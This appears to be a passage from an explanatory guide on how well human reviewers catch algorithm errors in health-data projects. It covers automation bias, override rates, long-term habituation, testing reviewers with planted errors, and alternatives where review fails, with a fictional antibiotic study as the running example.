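|---|---|---|---|
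| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can tell two similar birds apart can see when the AI has confused them, while someone who can barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones has little basis for overruling the AI.

This is a problem for the usual argument for human review. A reviewer is most useful when she is more accurate than the program, but projects often use a program because it is more accurate than a person, or at least much faster. The antibiotic team's nurses may be useful reviewers. They probably read a difficult note more accurately than the program, but they can't read two million of them. A pharmacist trying to predict kidney damage from the same data as the model may be less accurate than the model.

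Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

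The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that people improved more with AI that explained its output. They may not have caught more of the AI's errors, because explanations that persuade people to accept good advice would also improve results. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe both 2026 findings as exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

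These averages cover everyone from students to doctors, and the experiments rarely let people look up facts that the AI didn't have. A pharmacist who can ask a patient about ibuprofen has an advantage that most participants lacked.

### Evidence that people can resist wrong advice

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had that advantage. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that used government records to predict whether a child would have further contact with the child-welfare system, and scored each case from 1 to 20. If the program predicted a high enough risk that the child would have to leave home, it marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

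The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong values into the program, making some scores incorrect. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did.

The workers sent for investigation 66% of all cases marked "mandatory", but only 57% of those marked that way because of the fault. They did better still when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Their choices also seem to have been good. After investigation, social workers accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

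After the program arrived, the workers investigated more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones, so they weren't simply ignoring it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped the workers catch its mistakes. They heard the call and could open the underlying records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The program gave them only a number, with no explanation that might have discouraged them from looking further.

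This is encouraging, but the workers still followed most of the wrong "mandatory" marks. The study also treats the recalculated score as correct, when it is only what the program would have predicted without the fault. And a program's mistake is probably easier to overrule when it comes from missing data than when the data is complete and the prediction is still wrong. The closest parallel in the antibiotic study would be a kidney score calculated without a blood result that the pharmacist can see on her screen.

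Some recent medical trials also report little harm from AI assistance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6% of the total), and only 12 of those (0.2% of the total) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

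Those percentages look tiny next to the mammography results partly because they are percentages of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 1% of observations, for example, harm in 0.2% would mean that pathologists followed one wrong output in five. That would still be much better than the radiologists' result, but not negligible. To judge reviewers, a project team needs to know what they did when the output was wrong.

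*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real consultations and looked for signs that doctors were copying its assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is fairly good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors caught the chatbot's errors. The notes could look ordinary whether a doctor agreed with a correct assessment or overlooked a wrong one.

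### What an override rate can show

Hospitals and companies often know how many outputs their staff override, because the software records it. The rates vary widely. Allegheny's call workers overrode 34% of the "mandatory" marks. In the drug-safety pilot that CIOMS describes, staff corrected about 3.5% of the language model's items.

A rate like this combines two quite different actions, correcting wrong outputs and changing right ones. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and *d* and *w* are again the shares of wrong outputs corrected and right ones spoiled, then

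override rate = *d* × *e* + *w* × (1 − *e*)

(This assumes that every override of a wrong output corrects it. In practice a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.)

Many values of *d* and *w* give the same rate. Suppose two pharmacists each review 1,000 risk ratings, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day pharmacist | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
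| Night pharmacist | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

Both have an override rate of 5%. The day pharmacist halved the number of errors, while the night pharmacist made things 40% worse.

A very high override rate can also be fine. If a program that warns about dangerous drug combinations is so cautious that only 50 of its 1,000 warnings matter, doctors who dismiss the other 950 have an override rate of 95% and have made no mistakes. Doctors who are tired of the warnings and dismiss 95% of them without reading have the same rate, but they ignore nearly all of the 50 that matter.

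The override rate also depends on how much effort an override takes. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case, and would presumably have closed more if it had taken a single click. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, because the program, the patients or the reviewers may have changed, but the team has to look at individual cases to find out which.

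### What short experiments miss

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. A ward pharmacist might use the kidney model for years and come to trust it too much or get tired of it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, and only 51 of them dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

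Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a longer trial should measure. Suppose that, six months into a trial, pharmacists who have never used the kidney model identify 70% of the patients who need tests. Colleagues who get the model for the first time that week identify 80%, and those who have had it from the start identify 74%. The model's immediate effect is +10 percentage points, the habituation effect from getting used to it is −6, and the overall effect is their sum, +4.

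If the hospital then takes the model away from its long-term users and they identify only 65%, they are 5 points worse than colleagues who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call this a skilling effect, which is negative when people have lost some of their ability. They say the evidence on whether this happens is still at an early stage. A one-day experiment would have measured only the 10-point gain.

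Researchers running these trials often make the problem worse by randomising each decision separately, so that a pharmacist sees the score for about half of her patients. She gets used to the model more slowly than if she saw every score, and her experience with it may also affect how she treats the patients whose scores she doesn't see. The trial then gives a biased estimate of what would happen if the hospital used the model for everyone.

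Average accuracy can also hide growing automation bias. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. At first a pharmacist agrees with 70% of its answers, whether or not they are right, which makes her right 66% of the time. A year later she agrees with 90% of them and is right 82% of the time. Her accuracy has risen, but she now rejects only 10% of the model's errors, down from 30%. A trial that measured only accuracy would count this as an improvement, and for most patients it would be one, but the trial would not show that she had almost stopped catching the model's errors.

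Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. This design can measure all of these effects, but it may need many people. In one set of simulations, where automation bias grew over time and past use had a moderate effect, the design needed about 833 or more decision-makers to give a more accurate overall estimate than randomising each decision. Few hospitals have that many pharmacists. A smaller trial could still be worthwhile for detecting habituation, which the usual design can't easily measure.

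Experiments also contain far more errors than most real work. The advice was wrong in 30% of the main set in the 2023 mammography experiment, and in half of the cases for the physicians in Pakistan who received faulty advice. A pharmacist whose model is wrong 2% of the time might see one bad score in every 50. She has less reason to stay alert than a participant who sees frequent mistakes, so she may catch a smaller share of them. But she is also responsible for real patients and can talk to them. These experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

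### What rates should a project assume?

A team needs some estimate of *d* and *w* before it has measured its own reviewers. Three of the studies give figures for both, or at least a limit:

| Reviewers | Wrong outputs corrected (*d*) | Right outputs changed or contradicted (*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 46% | 18% |
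| Physicians answering questions on skin conditions (Chanda and colleagues) | 34% | 10% |
| Call workers, "mandatory" marks (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | 43% | Less than 34% |

The tasks are too different for an average to mean much. But where reviewers have to use judgment, as with an image, a diagnosis or a risk score, a project could reasonably start by assuming that they correct a third of the algorithm's errors and wrongly change a tenth of its correct outputs. It should also check whether its plan would still work if both figures were 20%.

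These assumptions are much more pessimistic than those usually implied by a protocol that says "a clinician will review the output". Suppose a model is wrong 6% of the time and a clinician with these rates reviews everything. She leaves two thirds of the errors uncorrected, which is 4% of all outputs, and turns about another 9% from correct to wrong. The error rate rises from 6% to about 13%. Even if her time were free, her review would reduce errors only among outputs with more than a 23% chance of being wrong. With the costs from the earlier nurse example, the threshold for review would be about 35%, compared with 8.5% for the stronger nurse.

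Most of the harm in this estimate comes from the assumption that reviewers wrongly change 10% of correct outputs. That rate may be too high for a reviewer who overrides only when she can cite a fact. A nurse comparing a label with a short note should rarely change a correct label. She should also catch more errors than a radiologist judging a difficult image, because she can check the label against the text, much as the physicians who oversaw g-AMIE could correct made-up details by checking the transcript. None of these studies measured that kind of checking well enough to give a figure, so a team that wants to assume reviewers catch 80% of errors would need to show it by planting errors in its own data.

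The team should be more pessimistic about whether reviewers will catch what the program misses. Readers in the 2026 mammography study found only 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, although they had found 71% of the same cancers when reading without it. A nurse who sees "no kidney disease" at the top of the screen may also read the note less carefully, so the team should plant missed cases as well as false labels.

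The test has to include enough planted errors to give a useful estimate. If a nurse catches 17 of 50, her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 22% and 48%. The team would also have to repeat the test after a few months, because by then she may have got used to the program.

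## What makes human review work, and what can be done where it does not?

A team can plant errors in a nurse's work to find out how many she misses. Governments that require human review rarely ask for such a test. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and similar documents. None required agencies to test how well people and an algorithm worked together before adopting the algorithm.

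### How a requirement for review can do harm

Green argues that people usually can't do what human oversight policies require. Agencies ask staff to judge an algorithm that usually predicts better than they do, and judging it can be harder than making a prediction from scratch. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

If people can't review an algorithm's output well, requiring them to do so makes a poor algorithm look safe. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a program's estimate of a defendant's risk when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is what worried the court.

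Suppose the note-reading program in the invented antibiotic study mislabels a quarter of the notes from one hospital. On this argument, the team should improve the program or stop using it there, because a nurse who catches a third of the errors would still leave at least one label in six wrong.

Human review also lets an organisation blame individuals for a system's errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the program was wrong 96% of the time, and the force's leaders had chosen to use it.

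Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people like these to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error because operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

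Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the fault because the machine indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose. Elish also points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. People are more likely to blame an operator straight after a well-publicised accident.

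Suppose a newspaper reports that the antibiotic study wrongly called antibiotic A safe. The university can truthfully reply that a nurse approved the labels, and its log will show her name beside each one. But if she saw only one highlighted sentence from each note, she was in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. The log should therefore also record what she could see and how long she had to review it.

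### Making the institution prove its case

Green wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency has to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Green considers some uses, including police facial recognition, unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake. The table adds health data examples to Green's four combinations of these two factors.

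| | Decision needs little individual judgment | Decision needs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-tested, transparent algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm, as when blocking a table with a count below ten | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm if research shows that it helps, as when choosing an antibiotic for someone with a high kidney risk score |
| **Untested or faulty algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm if research shows that it helps, as when reading notes from a hospital with unfamiliar abbreviations | Only people, as when judging whether a study could stigmatise a small community |

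If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. Green suggests quick experiments with lay people to find problems, then tests with the staff who will use the algorithm. Lay people can't judge most clinical notes, but an experiment with them could show the antibiotic team that nobody notices the override button. Once the algorithm is in use, the agency keeps tracking overrides, for instance to check for racial disparities.

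In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar rule for surveillance technology in 2018. City departments submit a report, and the council discusses it at a public meeting before voting.

The antibiotic team could adopt most of Green's first stage by publishing its test results with the study protocol and letting a steering group that includes patients reject the program. Green was writing about high-stakes government decisions, and a council vote on every note-reading program would be excessive.

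### Is imperfect review still worth having?

Reviewers who miss most errors can still prevent some harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, but call the overall research mixed. Green accepts that better design could help, such as having people give their own answer before they see the algorithm's.

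The disagreement is about what to assume until someone has tested the reviewers. Green would assume that review doesn't work. That seems right when the reviewer is the only reason to think a weak program is safe enough to use. The assumption matters less when the program is good enough by itself and the reviewer is an extra precaution, rarely changing a correct output to a wrong one.

Human review also has purposes that error counts don't measure. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, is as critical of human review as Green, and argues that an organisation with enough staff to review all its decisions properly wouldn't need to automate them. But Clyde thinks people want a human involved to discuss a decision with them and justify it. That purpose justifies giving a patient a pharmacist to talk to, but not employing a clerk who only clicks "approve".

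Institutions fail too, which is a problem for Green's alternative. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system called Robodebt compared tax records with the income people had reported to the benefits agency, and often issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that targets rewarded volume over accuracy and many employees processed notices without a proper review. An agency with such targets could easily overstate how well its own reviewers work.

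Outsiders can challenge such a report only if they have some power. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the regulator used the algorithm. Green admits that the problem of how to involve the public well is still unsolved.

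### What a reviewer needs

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person oversees a system effectively only if she has causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit her role. How much of each she needs depends on the task. The EDPS builds on this account and lists twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly make about oversight. In many of them, organisations assume that one of the four conditions is already met.

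A reviewer has causal power if her action can change the result. She has none if the stop button is broken. The same fault can be harder to notice in data projects. For example, a nurse might correct 40 labels in the afternoon, but the program then runs again overnight and overwrites them all.

The reviewer also has to know enough to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. Gaube and colleagues divide this into three parts: the right information has to reach her, she has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. In the Basque Country, judges and police use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS cites reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

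Self-control means that the reviewer can keep her attention on the task, make up her own mind and act on her decision. She lacks it if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The EDPS uses the term "agency" instead, and adds that reviewers must be able to override an output without fearing the consequences. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

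Finally, the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk of harm, while giving proper weight to everyone's interests. An investigator who needs 200 more patients may enrol some whose eligibility is doubtful. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a fair system and others from a biased one. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the biased ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, although designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions.

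Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone with causal power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the result. A team can use these three conditions to avoid creating a moral crumple zone. If the nurse lacks any of them, the team can't fairly blame her for a missed error and shouldn't present her approval as a safeguard.

Holding reviewers to account can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may let a wrong output stand if they would have to file a report to change it. A nurse who has to write a paragraph only when she disagrees will be tempted to agree. The team could instead ask her for a one-line explanation of each override and of a random tenth of the outputs she accepts.

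### Testing the arrangement

The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a technique already used in security screening that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they caught them. The unpredictability keeps screeners alert, and the feedback helps them learn.

The antibiotic team could do something similar with its nurses, planting mistakes that should be ones the program has really made. The nurses should know that tests happen but not which notes are tests. The software should tag every planted label so that none can reach the study's data. If one note in 50 is a test, a nurse who reads 200 notes a day will see four tests a day and 50 in about 13 working days.

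A low detection rate means that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify what to fix. To find out, the team can take the errors the nurse missed and put them through review again under different conditions.

| What the team finds | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist with plenty of time can't find the error on the same screen | The information isn't there | Show the whole note and the blood results |
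| The specialist finds it, but other nurses miss it even without seeing the program's label | They lack the knowledge | Train them on real failures, or choose another reviewer |
| Nurses find it without the label but miss it with the label | Automation bias | Ask for their answer before showing the program's |
| Nurses find such errors in the morning but miss them late in the day | Tiredness | Give them fewer notes and more breaks |
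| A nurse noticed the error but left it alone | She didn't feel free to disagree | Make overrides easier and change any target that discourages them |

The team would need to use different nurses, or wait a few weeks, so that nobody recognises a note from the first test.

Time per case is easier to check. At an ordinary reading speed, a 600-word note takes about two and a half minutes, so 400 notes would take nearly 17 hours. If the log shows that a nurse approved 400 such notes in a day, she can't have read them all. A long time on a note is much weaker evidence that she read it, since she may have left it open while she went to lunch.

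The team can test whether reviewers are free to disagree by putting a correction through the whole process and checking whether it survives in the final dataset. It can also compare the effort of accepting and rejecting an output, because a nurse who can accept a label with one click but has to complete a form to reject it has an incentive to accept it. Someone other than her manager should ask whether she has ever accepted an output she thought was wrong, and why.

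The EDPS distinguishes between having a second reviewer check the first one's decision and having both reviewers judge the case separately. Working separately keeps the first reviewer's opinion from influencing the second. The team still has to decide who acts on a problem. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither overseer would feel fully responsible.

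None of these tests has an agreed pass mark. The EDPS says standard measures of oversight are urgently needed, and Gaube and colleagues note that regulatory requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria. The team should therefore choose its own pass mark before testing begins. For example, it could require a nurse to leave fewer errors than the program makes alone and to catch at least 60% of planted cases in which the program missed kidney disease. The team should also write down in advance what will happen if she fails. Otherwise, a team that has planned its schedule around the program will be tempted to lower the mark.

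### Where there are too few specialists

Some clinics have no reviewer to test. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses software used in Tanzania to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It can work without internet access or a trained reader on site, which is its main attraction where radiologists are scarce. In an early study that compared people with confirmed tuberculosis to people without it, the software gave the person with tuberculosis the higher score in 84% of pairs. But patients don't learn that a program read their X-ray, and they have no formal way to ask a person to check the result.

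Brown and Yamoah want human override to be a structural requirement for any system that produces a diagnosis or sets a patient's priority without mandatory review. A patient or clinician must be able to have a health professional review the output before anyone acts on it. Buyers should check that this is possible before they sign a contract, and reject the system if it isn't. Hospitals and health ministries can enforce this rule through their contracts without waiting for new laws. That is useful in a region where, according to Brown and Yamoah, no country had formal AI regulation as of 2024.

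An override helps a patient only if someone responds in time, so it is of little use when the nearest radiologist takes three weeks to reply. A patient whom the program wrongly clears also has no reason to ask for a review. Brown and Yamoah call their principles hypotheses and leave the question of whether override is feasible in poorly resourced clinics to future research.

A clinic could still make good use of a little expert time. Suppose it screens 100 people a day and a radiologist in the city can read 12 of their X-rays. She could start with any results that patients or staff question, then read those closest to the program's cut-off, and reserve three of the 12 readings for randomly chosen patients whom the program cleared. The clinic's nurse may not be able to read an X-ray, but she can notice that a man the program cleared has been coughing up blood for a month, and she should have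 the authority to send him for a laboratory test.

Where radiologists are scarce, requiring one to read every X-ray would probably do patients more harm than good, since most would then get no screening at all. This argument doesn't apply to a hospital with six radiologists.

### When reviewers fail the test

If better screens, training and working conditions don't help enough, a team has other ways to reduce the harm.

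| Alternative | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the program for less | Its errors are concentrated in one hospital, group or task | Others lose the benefit, and staff may gradually widen its use again |
| Add automatic checks | An error contradicts other data, such as a blood result | The check may share the program's blind spot |
| Bring in outside auditors | Faults appear only across many cases, or managers would rather not find them | Harm may occur before the audit |
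| Allow appeals | People know about the decision and have facts to add | It misses people who don't know or can't appeal |
| Don't use the program | A mistake would be grave and irreversible, or the use violates people's rights | People may lose something useful |

Most teams will need to combine these. If nurses keep missing cases at the hospital with unfamiliar abbreviations, the antibiotic team could stop using the program on that hospital's notes and use blood results to look for missed cases at the other three.

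Auditors can study the reviewers as well as the program. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which raises questions about whether they were using their own judgment. The EDPS also describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to limit auditors' terms so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they inspect. People should be able to challenge the oversight arrangements in court.

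The EDPS rejects all these repairs for some systems. It says the law should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights, and that employers should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. A program that finds kidney disease in notes is very different from these systems, so the team has to weigh what it would lose by giving the program up.

Suppose nurses read the notes of 2,500 patients on each antibiotic instead. If the true rates of kidney damage were 3.1% and 2.4%, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.9 percentage points. That is larger than the 0.7-point difference, so the study probably couldn't show that antibiotic A is worse. The team might do better to keep the program and use the nurses' review of those 5,000 patients to measure how often it is wrong for each drug. The team could then correct the totals for everyone else and report how much uncertainty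 the correction adds.
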